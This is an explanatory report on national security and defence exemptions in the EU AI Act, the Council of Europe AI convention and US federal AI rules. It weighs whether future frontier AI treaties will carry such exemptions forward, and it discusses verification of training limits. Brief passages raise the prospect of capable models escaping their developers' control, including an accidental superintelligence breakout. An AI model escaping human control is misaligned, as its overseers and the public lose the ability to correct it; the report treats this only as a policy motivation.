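# National security exemptions in AI laws and treaties, and whether frontier AI agreements will inherit them

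## What a national security exemption is and why it matters for AI agreements

A national security exemption is a clause in a law or treaty that frees security or defence activity from rules that would otherwise apply. States have long put such clauses in trade and investment treaties, and the first general rules on artificial intelligence have them too. The European Union's AI Act, the Council of Europe's convention on AI and the United States government's rules for AI in its civilian agencies all exempt national security or defence activity, though they define the exemption differently.

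Governments and researchers have begun to discuss international agreements on the most capable AI models because they are concerned that these models could help someone build a weapon or could escape their developers' control. Armed forces and intelligence services want the same models. If an agreement included the usual national security exemption, it might not cover the programmes that worry other states most.

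### The three instruments

The AI Act is an EU regulation, so it binds companies and public bodies directly in every member state. It came into force in August 2024 (Eunews, 2024), and its duties take effect in stages. The bans on certain uses of AI began to apply on 2 February 2025, but about a year later the Future of Privacy Forum's *Red Lines under the EU AI Act* identified no announced enforcement action under them.

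The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of 46 states, separate from the EU. Its AI convention is a treaty that will bind only the parties that ratify it. The convention opened for signature on 5 September 2024 and needs five ratifications to enter into force, at least three of them from Council member states (Rotenberg, 2025, *Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence and Human Rights*). The EU ratified it on 15 May 2026 (Council of Europe, 2026), but in October 2026 the Dutch Treaty Database's *Council of Europe Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence* showed 21 signatories and no other ratification. Because the EU is not a member of the Council, no member state had yet ratified.

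In the United States, the Office of Management and Budget issued the relevant civilian rules in April 2025 as memorandum M-25-21. The memorandum binds federal agencies in their own use of AI but does not cover "national security systems", the legal term for government information systems that serve intelligence, military command, weapons or similar functions. A presidential memorandum of October 2024 and a companion framework governed AI in those systems until 5 June 2026. On that date, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026) rescinded and replaced them and ordered a new governance policy within 90 days.

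### What a clause removes, and who decides

The word "exemption" covers clauses with very different effects. One kind, the scope exclusion, removes an activity from a law or treaty entirely. The AI Act excludes systems that serve exclusively military, defence or national security purposes. An intelligence agency that runs face recognition software solely for national security therefore has no duties under the Act for that software, and no regulator can use the Act to check how well it works. Constitutional or human rights law may still bind the agency.

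A justified restriction leaves the rule in place and allows only departures that are lawful, necessary and proportionate. The standard European example is Article 8 of the 1950 European Convention on Human Rights. It protects private life, family life, home and correspondence, and its second paragraph permits a public authority to interfere with them for national security, among other aims.

The European Court of Human Rights' *Guide on Article 8 of the Convention* (2024) explains how judges apply this. They first ask whether the complaint falls under Article 8 and whether the state has interfered with the right. If it has, they ask whether the interference had a basis in domestic law, and whether that law was accessible, clear enough for people to foresee its effects, and equipped with safeguards against abuse. A state that fails this test loses, whatever its reasons. Next, the government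 must show that it pursued one of the permitted aims. The Court says this check is usually brief, so most governments that cite security pass it. Finally, judges ask whether the interference was "necessary in a democratic society", which includes weighing the harm to the individual against the benefit to the public.

Governments do lose such cases. The European Court of Human Rights' press release *UK surveillance regime* (2021) reports that in May 2021 the Court unanimously found that the British system for intercepting communications in bulk had violated Article 8. Duroy and Scheinin (2026), in *National Security as Exception*, nonetheless count that judgment as a step backwards. They argue that in mass surveillance cases the Court no longer asks whether the practice is proportionate at all and looks mainly at procedure, which shows states how to make bulk surveillance appear compliant.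 On their reading, national security has changed from an aim that a state must justify into a "de facto exception" to the right. If they are correct, a justified restriction can move closer to a scope exclusion without any change to the treaty's text. The two still differ, because under a scope exclusion the British government would not have had to defend its system in court.

Both kinds of clause leave open who decides whether a given activity qualifies. A self-judging clause gives that decision to the state relying on it, usually by using the verb "considers". For example, Article XXI of the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade, the main treaty on trade in goods, allows a state to take action "which it considers necessary" for its essential security interests. *Self-judgment in international law* (Eichberger, 2024) traces a long dispute over the verb's legal effect. In *Nicaragua v. United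 States* (1986), the International Court of Justice reviewed an American security claim because the treaty referred only to "necessary" measures. The United States responded by routinely including "considers" in its investment treaties.

Judges later found a way to review even those clauses. In *Djibouti v. France* (2008), the same court held that a state with wide discretion must still use it in good faith. In a dispute between Ukraine and Russia, a World Trade Organization panel required the measure to be at least a plausible response to the security interest the state had named. The test is lenient, and France and Russia both passed it. The first state to fail was Saudi Arabia, which had refused to prosecute a broadcaster that pirated a Qatari company's programmes. The panel in that case saw no connection between the refusal and Saudi Arabia's decision to cut off dealings with Qatar.

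Some governments have also worded their treaties to limit what a tribunal can decide. Under a footnote in the 2006 trade agreement between the United States and Peru, any tribunal that hears a security claim must "find that the exception applies". Clauses can therefore be self-judging to different degrees, and small differences in wording matter a good deal.

### National security, defence and public security

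The terms "defence", "national security" and "public security" overlap in ordinary speech, but they can lead to opposite legal results. Defence concerns the armed forces and the use of military force. National security means protecting the state itself from threats such as espionage and terrorism, and intelligence services do much of this work. Public security is the everyday protection of people and public order, including most policing and crowd safety. The AI Act, whose text appears in Mishcon de Reya's *Article 2 Scope*, excludes defence and national security, giving separate reasons for each, but covers law enforcement and public security.

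If border police use a camera system whose software rates the security risk that each traveller poses at a crossing, the system belongs to a category that the Act lists as high-risk, in the annex that Springlex (2024) reproduces. Its maker must then test it, document it and design it so that a person can oversee it. (The public may still not hear of it, because migration and law enforcement authorities need not enter their high-risk systems in the public register, as EDRi, a network of digital rights groups, points out.) If an intelligence service runs the same system exclusively to spot foreign agents, or the army uses it only to watch for an incursion, none of the maker's duties apply.

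The exemption is harder to apply when the police and the intelligence service share the cameras. The system is then dual-use, meaning it serves civilian purposes as well as military or security ones. If a provider supplies a system for both kinds of purpose, the AI Act covers the system and the provider must comply, but the intelligence service's own use for national security remains exempt.

Much therefore depends on who decides what counts as national security. EDRi regards the exemption as a blanket one that governments could in theory invoke for any matter of migration, policing or security. A contributor to Verfassungsblog, a forum for constitutional lawyers, reports similar fears about border management and adds that the member states have no common definition of national security, which makes it very hard to separate from public security. By contrast, the European Commission's guidance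 on the banned practices, as summarized in eucrim's *Guidelines on Prohibited AI Practices*, stresses that the exclusions should be read narrowly so that they do not undermine the Act.

Governments do not always describe their uses of AI as national security measures, even though that label would exempt them. French officials justified the AI cameras that watched crowds for "abnormal behavior" at the 2024 Paris Olympics as a public security measure, according to Tech Policy Press' *When National Security Becomes a Shield for Evading AI Accountability*. But the Act's duties did not yet apply that summer, so officials had little to gain under it by calling the cameras a national security measure.

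### What a frontier AI agreement would ask of states

A frontier AI agreement is an existing or proposed international agreement that limits or monitors the development of the most capable AI models. These are general-purpose models, which can perform a wide range of tasks and be built into many different systems. CSIS's *The Biden Administration’s National Security Memorandum on AI Explained* reports that the 2024 US memorandum defined a frontier model as a general-purpose system "near the cutting-edge of performance". Which models count as frontier therefore changes as the technology advances.

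At its lightest, an AI agreement could require a state to declare certain facts, such as where the largest data centres are or when a developer plans to train a model above a given size. The state might also have to report safety test results and any serious accidents. A more demanding agreement could require it to let inspectors or other governments check its declarations, or to accept limits, such as a cap on the computing power used to train one model. An exemption from reporting leaves the other parties less well informed, while an exemption from a limit can defeat the limit's purpose.

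A national security exemption does less damage to a human rights treaty, because the treaty can still protect everyone the exemption doesn't affect. Norway has signed the Council of Europe's convention and declared that it will apply the principles to private companies. Once the treaty binds Norway, job applicants turned down by biased software should be better protected. Exempting the Norwegian intelligence service is a serious loss for the people it watches, but it doesn't reduce the protection for those applicants.

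Suppose ten states agree not to train AI models above a certain size because they fear nobody could reliably control them. Nine keep to the limit everywhere, but the tenth holds only its companies to it and trains a larger model in a defence laboratory, as an exemption allows. If the fear was well founded, people in all ten countries bear the risk. Each of the other nine governments also has a reason to start its own exempt programme before a rival does. The exemption could therefore erode compliance well beyond the programmes it covers.

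The strength of this argument depends on the danger the agreement addresses. If the danger is that criminals will misuse publicly sold models, a military model in a guarded facility adds much less to the risk, and an agreement with an exemption could still achieve most of its purpose. The argument's strength also depends on whether armed forces build their own models or buy them. NSPM-11 directs American security agencies to adapt commercial and open-source AI and to give their staff the most advanced frontier models "without delay". As long as the military depends on commercial developers, a limit on those developers also limits the military.

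But that indirect effect would disappear if the exemption depended on the purpose of the work, as the AI Act's does for both public and private entities. A company that trained a model exclusively for a defence ministry would then be outside the limit, even if it used the same staff and data centre as for its commercial products.

It also matters more who decides whether an exemption applies, because other governments can see a tariff but may be unable to find out what a secret training programme contains. Review after the fact is also slow. Djibouti asked France for the disputed files in 2004 and the judgment came in 2008, and AI developers release several generations of models in four years.

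If future frontier AI agreements contain the same exemption as the three existing instruments, they may not work at all. Negotiators may take the exemption from the AI Act, the convention or American practice, in which case we would expect borrowed wording or delegates who cite the earlier texts. But states guarded their military secrets long before anyone regulated AI, and they might insist on the same clause even if none of the three instruments existed. If negotiators include the exemption because of precedent, narrowing the clauses in today's instruments would help. If they include it because states want to protect their secrets, redrafting those clauses would change little, and it would be more useful to develop inspection methods that let a state prove it is keeping to a limit without revealing its other secrets to a rival.

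## Three views on whether frontier AI agreements will exempt military programmes

Writers on AI governance take three positions on the exemption. Some expect it to reappear in any frontier agreement, because governments will not open their most valuable programmes to outsiders. A second group thinks an agreement on civilian AI would be worth having even if it left military programmes to separate talks. Others want an agreement to cover every programme and think one with an exemption would fail.

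The view that the exemption will reappear is a forecast, and a person can hold it while thinking that the exemption would do little harm. The other two views are about what an agreement should cover. Supporters of a civilian agreement and supporters of full coverage disagree mainly because they have different dangers in mind.

### The exemption will be inherited

Nobody seems to have argued this view in full, but several writers supply parts of it, and the recent behaviour of governments supplies more.

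The argument starts from the Council of Europe's convention, which requires little of intelligence services by the standards of security policy. It sets out principles on rights and accountability but gives foreign inspectors no access. Governments still exempted their national security activities from it, over the objections of human rights groups. A frontier agreement could require the same governments to declare their largest training runs, admit inspectors or stop a programme altogether. Since they refused the convention's lighter duties, they will presumably refuse these too.

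Secrecy makes a refusal more likely. To prove that it is keeping a limit, a state must reveal something about its programme, and a rival may learn from this where the programme is weak. If a defence ministry had trained a model on images from its spy satellites, for example, an inspector who checked the training data would also learn what the satellites can see. Harack, Trager and colleagues (2025), in *Verification for International AI Governance*, call this problem the transparency-security tradeoff and regard it as the central political difficulty for some AI agreements. They add that armed forces and intelligence services may resist any rule on their conduct because they expect it to handicap the state.

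Governments have recently turned down much weaker commitments. In February 2026, officials from 85 countries met in A Coruña, Spain, for a summit on responsible military AI. According to Capacity's *US and China snub military AI agreement at global summit* (2026), the draft declaration was non-binding and covered human oversight of weapons, clear chains of command, risk assessments and staff training. The United States and China did not sign it. *Prospects Have Dimmed for Autonomous Weapons Guardrails*, from the Canadian think tank CIGI, reports only 35 signatories, whereas more than 60 countries, including the United States, signed the previous summit's text in 2024. Tsagas's *Fears of helping the enemy are blocking international agreements on AI* attributes the lack of agreement to countries' fear that they would help their adversaries.

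The American lead over China in AI gives Washington another reason to refuse. Mahmood (2026), in *The AI accord leaves weapons out*, observes that the nuclear treaties capped both superpowers' warheads at equal levels. Mahmood argues that no agreement between unequal states on a critical technology has ever removed the leader's advantage or held back the other side's development. (The naval treaty of 1922, which held Japan to a smaller battle fleet than Britain's or America's, does not fit this claim well.) By the estimates Mahmood cites, American AI laboratories are six to twelve months ahead of Chinese ones, and policymakers in Washington want a lead of up to two years before they negotiate. A government with that aim would have little reason to let an agreement slow its military programmes.

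The way diplomats draft treaties may also lead frontier AI agreements to exempt military programmes. Negotiators like to start from text their governments have already accepted. Government lawyers have approved the wording of existing exemptions, so a delegate can propose it without asking for new instructions. A delegate who opposes it has to explain why their own government accepted it elsewhere.

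An agreement could leave out military programmes without containing an exemption, because some proposals would build the international rules on domestic ones. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025), for example, presents its proposed treaty on advanced chips partly as an extension of domestic regulation to the international level. But domestic rules often exclude defence. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) gives the AI Act's exclusion as the clearest instance and reports comparable ones across its sample. If an international standard only required states to have and enforce such laws, it would not cover the military programmes those laws exclude.

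The comparison with human rights is the weakest part of the case. A government that accepts human rights duties for its intelligence service gets no restraint from a rival in return, whereas a limit on frontier AI would also bind the rival's laboratories. Governments have accepted intrusive inspection of their missiles in exchange for that kind of restraint. China, one of the two leading states, may even want such a limit. The National Institute for Public Policy (2026), an American think tank that distrusts accommodation with Beijing, believes that China strongly favours arms control on AI.

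The recent refusals are also consistent with the leading states never concluding a frontier AI agreement. Mahmood's argument about unequal powers supports that prediction at least as well as the prediction that they will conclude one with an exemption.

### An exemption is acceptable

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) makes the fullest case for a civilian agreement. The agreement would cover all AI except systems "built under the direct authority of the state for sensitive purposes", such as military or intelligence work. The paper proposes an International AI Organization, similar to the bodies that set international standards for aviation, shipping and the control of money laundering.

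The organisation would certify countries and leave companies to national regulators. Member states would agree on minimum safety standards, and the organisation would check whether each country's laws and regulators met them. Certified countries would refuse goods whose supply chains include AI from uncertified countries, and could also stop selling those countries advanced chips.

Aviation already works in a similar way. The UN's aviation agency publishes audits of each country's safety oversight, and the American regulator can bar the airlines of a country that falls short. Trager and colleagues also describe a stronger version, in which each member must write the trade restrictions into its own law. The restrictions would then apply to a violator unless governments acted together to stop them, whereas most treaties require governments to act together to punish a violator.

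Trager and colleagues give three reasons for starting with civilian AI. First, companies build most of the leading models. In 2022, American firms invested about $47 billion in AI, while the American government invested about $3 billion. Second, governments were already discussing civilian rules at home, so an international version looked feasible. Third, arms control often fails and tends to be slow, and they did not want it to delay civilian rules.

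They still treat military AI as dangerous. Armed forces control most of humanity's most dangerous capabilities, they write, and the states that have fallen behind may have the strongest incentive to cut corners on safety. They call the regulation of military AI urgent, want governments to pursue it in parallel, and describe an agency covering both civilian and military uses as a desirable goal. In *Proposing an International Governance Regime for Civilian AI*, Trager, Kreps and Harack leave out military and intelligence systems because they expect these to need a distinct regulatory approach.

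A civilian agreement might also improve military AI indirectly. Besides the effect on the commercial products that armed forces buy, Trager and colleagues expect military systems to be judged against civilian standards. They also think inspectors could later apply what they had learned from monitoring companies to military AI. Harack's presentation *International governance of civilian AI via jurisdictional certification* (2024) lists "laying the groundwork for governing military AI" among the proposal's advantages.

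The case for a civilian-only agreement is strongest if commercial models pose most of the danger. Governments that insist on covering military programmes too might get no agreement for a decade. In that time, a civilian agreement could subject most frontier models to common safety tests, including the commercial models that armies buy.

Other forums would then handle military programmes, and several already exist. The UN General Assembly agreed to hold informal exchanges on military AI in 2026, according to SIPRI, a peace research institute in Stockholm, and talks on autonomous weapons have expanded from Geneva to New York. In May 2026 the leaders of the United States and China agreed to open an intergovernmental dialogue on AI, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Development, Application, and Governance of Artificial Intelligence in China and the U.S* (2026). Shortly before they met, CNAS (2026),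 a Washington think tank, had urged President Trump to begin with nuclear weapons and to let working-level experts discuss the role of AI in nuclear operations.

Perry World House's *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025) considers traditional arms control ill-suited to artificial general intelligence, meaning AI that can do most of what people can do. It proposes new models of governance, including an "AI cartel" that would distinguish military from civilian applications.

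So far the military forums have produced little. After a summit in Shenzhen in November 2026, the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, announced that Trump and Xi Jinping had agreed that humans should be involved in military AI decisions (Lawder and Chiacu 2026, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). A week later neither government had explained how this would work, according to *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI* (Udinmwen 2026). The forum in A Coruña failed to win over either country, which is further evidence that a subject can have its own forum and still go unregulated.

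These forums also mostly discuss how armed forces use AI, especially whether a person controls a weapon, whereas a frontier agreement would limit the models that laboratories train. A promise that a person will approve every major strike does not limit the model that a defence laboratory trains. If the danger arises during training or soon after it, the civilian agreement would not cover it because the laboratory would be exempt, and the military talks might never discuss it.

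Trager, Harack, Anka Reuel and Ranjit Lall, four of the proposal's twelve authors, have since extended their work to the programmes it left out. In the 2025 study of verification, which they co-wrote, they assume that armed forces and intelligence agencies will use AI for sensitive purposes, and that future treaties might have to govern even those uses in detail. They note that most earlier proposals, including their own, dealt with civilian AI and that military AI remains "underexplored".

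The findings of Harack and colleagues weaken one of the original reasons for the exemption. If a few years of work would let states check each other's large training runs without exposing secrets, states could limit such runs without waiting for the slow progress of arms control in general. Harack and colleagues do not withdraw the civilian proposal, however, and they say they are analysing possible agreements, not endorsing them.

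### The precedents do not bind, and an agreement with the exemption would fail

This view combines a claim about law with a claim about what a frontier agreement needs in order to work. Several writers argue for or assume the second claim. Nobody seems to have made the legal claim about AI agreements in print, although the argument is fairly simple.

The European drafters worked within institutions with limited powers. The EU's treaties leave national security to the member states, and the Council of Europe's founding statute excludes national defence from its work. An exemption in a law from such a body may reflect only the limits of what the body could regulate. It is not evidence of what the same governments would accept in security negotiations, which their foreign and defence ministries would probably lead. Treaty law also does not oblige negotiators to repeat a clause from an earlier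 treaty on a different subject.

On this view, a frontier agreement would have more in common with security treaties, because it would exist to protect states from one another's programmes as well as from accidents and criminals. Researchers who design such agreements already look to those treaties for models. *Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) examines the purpose, powers, governance and non-compliance cases of past agreements on nuclear technology, chemical weapons, biosecurity and export controls. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher, 2024) concentrates on AI development that involves states. *AI Verification* (Harack, 2026) compares verifying AI agreements to arms control and suggests that peace might one day depend on proof that no state is building superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable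 than people.

The argument that an agreement exempting military programmes would fail depends on the kind of danger the agreement addresses. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which regards superintelligence as a threat to human survival, has drafted a treaty that forbids every party to develop it "by any means". The commentary in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) says the ban has to be this broad because even one breakout anywhere would be too many, and someone could cause it by accident. The result would be the same whether the laboratory belonged to a company or an army.

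Even governments that are less worried about superintelligence would find it hard to rely on an agreement that exempts military programmes. Harack and colleagues use the prisoner's dilemma to explain the problem. In this game, both players do better if both cooperate, but each is tempted to cheat. Cooperation can last if the same players meet repeatedly and each can detect cheating and respond to it. With good verification, a state would soon learn of a rival's oversized training run and could respond. An exemption would remove this protection, because the rival could declare the run to be military and refuse an inspection without breaking the agreement. The other parties would then have to guess what the model could do, and a cautious government would probably assume the worst.

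Those who expect the exemption to be inherited will reply that governments will never let rivals see military programmes. Supporters of full coverage answer that a state might prove its compliance without revealing much. In the scheme that Harack and colleagues describe, hardware in each data centre would produce short codes, called cryptographic commitments, that identify the data in a computation without revealing it. Later, the state would submit the original data to a neutral data centre that both sides had helped to build and secure. Software there would check that the data matched the codes and that the computation had followed the rules, and the other side would learn only the result.

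Harack thinks that the secure computing features in today's leading chips are probably good enough to check commercial models, but would not rely on them to protect state secrets from the United States or China. Harack and colleagues judge that rules on computing in data centres cannot be verified today but would be verifiable after about five years of serious effort. Martin and Kelly (2026) hold in *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* that outsiders can verify and audit limits on frontier development.

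Harack and colleagues are much less hopeful about AI inside weapons, where they expect verification to remain limited even after those five years. This suggests a compromise that none of the three views quite describes. An agreement could cover a defence ministry's large training runs but not the software in its drones and missiles. States would keep some of their most sensitive military secrets, and the exemption would be far narrower than the AI Act's.

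Politics may be a bigger obstacle to verification than technology. Uppsala University (2026) argues that verification has needed mutual trust at a moment when both sides felt highly vulnerable, and that the last such moment ended with the optimism that followed the Soviet collapse. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian nuclear arsenals, expired in February 2026 without a successor. Harack and colleagues see some hope in the Cold War record, because the superpowers entered nuclear negotiations out of fear for their own security. A frightening incident or a rival's sudden advance might likewise bring governments to negotiate over AI, but it could equally persuade them to race.

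### Where the views part

The three views rest on different answers to five questions. Evidence could narrow the disagreement on each question, but no single answer would settle which view is right.

Drafters may have exempted national security because they lacked authority over it, or because their governments did not want to be constrained. If the reason was limited authority, negotiators in a security forum could leave the exemption out, but governments that did not want to be constrained will want it in every forum. The American rules are evidence against limited authority, because a president commands both the civilian agencies and the armed forces, and the White House still chose to write separate rules. The European case is less clear. The Council of Europe's statute excludes national defence but not national security as a whole, so it cannot account for the entire exemption in the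 convention. The best evidence would be a record of which governments asked for the wording and why they said they wanted it.

A second disagreement concerns the parallel rules meant to govern exempted activity. Anyone who finds the exemption acceptable has to believe that these rules exist, or soon will, and that they are adequate. This is hard to check from outside. *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* left defence and national security out of its count because governments often don't publish the rules, and nobody can tell an unpublished rule from one that doesn't exist. A strict rule might also satisfy a country's own parliament without reassuring a rival. To reassure other parties to a frontier agreement, a state would need to show them the rule and give them some way to check that its armed forces follow it. A government can also change its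 own rules without consulting anyone, as the United States did in June 2026.

It is also uncertain whether drafters copy the exemption from earlier laws and treaties. Similar exemptions in many countries could mean that legislators copied the AI Act, or only that every government has an army and an intelligence service to protect. The answer makes little difference to the forecast that frontier agreements will contain the exemption. It matters mainly to people who hope to prevent the exemption by improving the precedents.

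Each view has precedents in older treaties. Trade agreements let states set aside their obligations for security reasons, whereas arms control treaties regulate weapons directly and sometimes allow foreign inspections. The nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, a popular model for AI proposals, let five states keep their nuclear weapons but barred its other members from acquiring any. Whether a treaty exempts military programmes may depend less on its subject than on how much governments fear being cheated. Harack and colleagues point out that states waited decades for workable verification before they agreed to ban chemical weapons. They banned biological weapons without verification, partly because the great powers doubted that secret violations would seriously threaten them. If leading states come to see frontier AI as decisive in war, they may insist on checking one another's military programmes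 or refuse to sign.

The last dispute is over whether civilian AI can be separated from military AI. A civilian agreement needs a line between them that outsiders can recognise. Kritski and Almeida (2026), in *Why Fear Matters in Governing Military AI*, doubt that AI lends itself to such a line, because its capabilities are hard to measure and increasingly tied to both commerce and military power. Trager and colleagues themselves describe the line in two ways. Their definition of civilian AI depends on who builds a system and why, but elsewhere they say the distinction depends on where people apply it. A commercial model that an army buys is civilian under the definition, but it has a military application once the army starts using it.

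The line between military and civilian use is even harder to draw for the inputs to AI. Harack and colleagues prefer governing chips and training to governing later uses, partly because chips and training are easier to control. But the same chips can train a customer service model one month and an intelligence model the next, and an inspector who looks only at the hardware will see no difference. Harack suggests that a state could prove that its civilian computing is used for civilian purposes. That would stop a government from hiding military work in a commercial data centre, but the other parties would still know nothing about the data centres it had declared military.

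## What the EU AI Act leaves out and how firm the legal ground is

A single paragraph of the AI Act, Article 2(3), excludes defence and national security from the Act's scope. The legislators gave their reasons in Recital 24. Recitals are the numbered explanations at the start of an EU law. Courts use them to interpret unclear articles, but a recital cannot override an article. The wording and its history help show whether the EU lacked the power to regulate these activities or its governments did not want it to.

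### The wording of Article 2(3)

The paragraph, which Mishcon de Reya reproduces in full, has three parts. The first begins by excluding "areas outside the scope of Union law". The EU may legislate only where its member states have given it the power, so these words add little by themselves. The Court of Justice of the European Union, which has the final say on what EU law means, has also interpreted such areas narrowly. In 2021 it held that a similar exclusion in EU data protection law did not cover Latvia's register of drivers' penalty points. The European Commission's *Commission Guidelines on prohibited artificial intelligence practices* (2025) cite that judgment as authority that road safety is not a matter of national security.

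Under the first part, the Act also may not "in any event" affect the member states' "competences" (the EU's term for legal powers) over national security, whatever type of body a state has entrusted with the work. A government can therefore hire a company for an intelligence task without losing this protection, but the company needs a mandate from the state.

Most disputes will probably concern the second part. It removes AI systems from the Act "where and in so far" as someone places them on the market, puts them into service or uses them "exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes". The Commission's guidelines explain these three terms. Placing a system on the market means supplying it in the EU for the first time in the course of business, whether or not the customer pays. Putting it into service means supplying it for first use, or starting to use one's own system,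 for its intended purpose. "Use" covers any later deployment.

The word "exclusively" suggests an all-or-nothing test, whereas "in so far" suggests that a system can be partly exempt. The two are consistent if the test applies separately to each event, such as a sale or a use. On that reading, if a company sells a system for both policing and intelligence work, the sale is not exempt, but an intelligence service's use of the system only for national security is.

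The exclusion applies to use "with or without modification", so it covers an army's use of ordinary commercial software unchanged. It also applies "regardless of the type of entity", so it depends on the purpose of the use rather than the identity of the user. A private contractor can qualify, while an army using AI to choose between applicants for civilian office jobs probably would not. Europol and Frontex, the EU's police and border agencies, do not qualify, because the Commission regards their activities as within the Act.

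The third part exempts systems that have not been marketed or put into service in the EU, if their output is used there only for military, defence or national security purposes. The Act normally covers foreign providers when their systems' output is used in the EU. *France spearheads member state campaign to dilute European AI regulation* (Maggiore, Miñano and Schumann, 2025) quotes an anonymous lawyer in the European Parliament who feared that France could use this exemption to buy data from Chinese satellites. If a foreign firm's software analysed the satellite images and only the French armed forces used the results, the software would be outside the Act.

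A regulator or a court can check a claim that a system serves only national security, because Article 2(3) is not a self-judging clause. But nobody has to announce that they are relying on the exclusion, so a challenge is possible only if a regulator or an affected person learns that the system exists. Much of the evidence at the point of sale also comes from the seller, because the Act defines a system's intended purpose by the provider's own instructions, sales material and technical documents.

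### How national security entered the text

The Commission's proposal of April 2021 excluded only AI systems "developed or used exclusively for military purposes". Its recital narrowed this exclusion to uses under the EU's common foreign and security policy. On its face, the proposal would have applied to intelligence services and police forces alike. The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law's *Scope of the EU Artificial Intelligence Act (AIA)* compares this text with the one that replaced it.

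The national security exclusion entered the text in the Council, where the member states' governments negotiate EU laws. In October 2021 Slovenia, which then chaired the Council, asked governments for written comments on the first 29 articles, and 18 of the 27 replied. Slovenia's next draft excluded systems for "military or national security purposes". Slovenia described this as the main change to the Act's scope in its progress report, the Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2021). It justified the change by the rule that national security remains each member state's sole responsibility, though it cited the wrong treaty, and it did not name the governments that had asked for the change.

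The final wording repeats, almost word for word, a clause the governments had tried to put into a proposed ePrivacy Regulation in 2021, as Plixavra Vogiatzoglou, a legal researcher at the University of Amsterdam, points out in Verfassungsblog's *The AI Act National Security Exception* (2024). Vogiatzoglou reads that clause as their response to rulings of October 2020 in which the Court of Justice had reviewed national surveillance laws. So governments do reuse exemptions they have already agreed on, but these were the same governments acting in the same institution under the same treaties, which is weak evidence that foreign ministries would carry the exemption into an arms control negotiation.

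The best evidence of who wanted the exclusion comes from minutes of the ambassadors' meetings, which Maggiore and colleagues obtained. On 18 November 2022, the day the ambassadors settled the Council's position, the French representative insisted that the exclusion of security and defence "must be maintained at all costs". Italy, Hungary, Romania, Sweden, the Czech Republic, Lithuania, Finland and Bulgaria supported France at a later meeting. By then, the draft had excluded national security for a year, so the minutes show which governments defended that addition, but the government that first proposed it remains unknown. Ministers adopted the Council's position unanimously on 6 December 2022.

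Police forces lobbied too, but mainly for other changes. Statewatch's *Automating Authority* quotes an internal document in which the European Clearing Board, an informal group of senior police officers, took credit for important changes to the Council's position. Its list includes the definition of AI, remote biometrics and exceptions for law enforcement, but not the national security exclusion.

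The European Center for Not-for-Profit Law, supported by EDRi, Access Now and others, offered the governments an alternative that limited the military exclusion to operations under the EU's foreign and security policy. It would also have replaced the exclusion of national security from the Act's scope with exemptions that a state had to show were strictly necessary and proportionate. EU law would have continued to apply to any activity already subject to it.

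The European Parliament resisted the exclusion until the end. The Council of the European Union's *Proposal for a Regulation of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2023) records that talks with Parliament on the Act's scope produced no agreement in early October 2023. National security, the bans and the rules for police were still unsettled later that month. The last round began on 6 December, and an official who was present told Maggiore and colleagues that the negotiators did not reach the bans until six in the morning. A source on Parliament's side said that the fight over national security was one of the toughest and that Parliament lost it.

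Governments are unlikely to have fought for two years over a clause they regarded as a formality. If the treaties already put national security beyond the reach of any EU law, the Act did not need to mention it. The French statement doesn't show what they feared. France may have objected to the Act's duties, or it may have expected the Court of Justice to interpret a text that didn't mention national security in the EU's favour, as the Court had done two years earlier.

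Legislators could have revised the exclusion in 2026, when *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2026) amended the AI Act to make it easier to apply. The regulation took effect on 27 July. According to the text in the Future of Life Institute's *Digital Omnibus on AI* (2026), it replaced two paragraphs of Article 2 and added another, but left Article 2(3) unchanged. The amendments dealt mainly with delays and paperwork, so this does not show that anyone reconsidered the exclusion and decided to keep it.

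### The reasons in Recital 24

The Future of Life Institute's *Recital 24* shows that the drafters justified the two halves of the exclusion differently, though they relied on Article 4(2) of the Treaty on European Union for both. That article obliges the EU to respect the essential functions of its member states, including territorial integrity, law and order, and national security, and adds that national security "remains the sole responsibility of each Member State".

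That sentence does not mention defence, so the drafters gave further reasons for excluding military systems. They said that the treaty has a separate chapter on defence policy and that defence is subject to public international law (the law between states), which they called the "more appropriate legal framework" for AI in the use of lethal force and in other military activities.

Constantino and van der Linden (2025), in *Artificial Intelligence (AI) Systems Not Covered by the AI Regulation*, list the treaties that would apply: the Hague Regulations of 1907, the four Geneva Conventions of 1949 and their three later protocols. These restrict how armed forces fight and treat people in their power, but contain no rules on training data or testing models before release, which are central to the AI Act. Constantino and van der Linden doubt that the treaties deter anyone, because enforcement comes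 years after a violation, if at all.

For national security, the drafters added that the work has its own nature and operational needs, and that specific national rules already govern it. Constantino and van der Linden test the claim about national rules against Dutch law. The country's 2017 intelligence services act requires the civilian service to ensure that its data are accurate and complete and that its algorithmic models are trustworthy. These duties resemble some of the AI Act's, so a Dutch citizen may lose little by the exclusion. But no EU rule obliges the other 26 member states to have such a law, and Constantino and van der Linden worry about states whose intelligence services already have a questionable record.

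Most of these reasons would not justify the same exclusion in a treaty on frontier AI. Such a treaty would be public international law, which is where the drafters wanted military AI to be regulated. The rule about sole responsibility divides power between the EU and its members, but it does not stop France or Germany from accepting limits on their own forces. It would matter only if the EU itself joined the treaty, and member states could then join too. The argument from operational needs, which is really about secrecy, is different because a government can make it in any negotiation.

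### Systems with mixed or changing purposes

The drafters put the rules for systems whose purpose changes in Recital 24 rather than in Article 2(3).

Suppose a company builds software that finds vehicles and people in drone footage, and sells it to an army for battlefield use only. The sale and use are exclusively military, so the Act imposes no duties on the company or the army.

The army then lends the software to a city police force for a month to help find a murder suspect. The purpose is now law enforcement, and under Recital 24 even temporary use for such a purpose brings a system within the Act. The recital makes the police force, as the user, responsible for compliance, and the Commission's guidelines add that it must check compliance before it starts using the software. The Act would still apply if soldiers operated the software, because its definition of law enforcement includes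 work that others do on behalf of the police.

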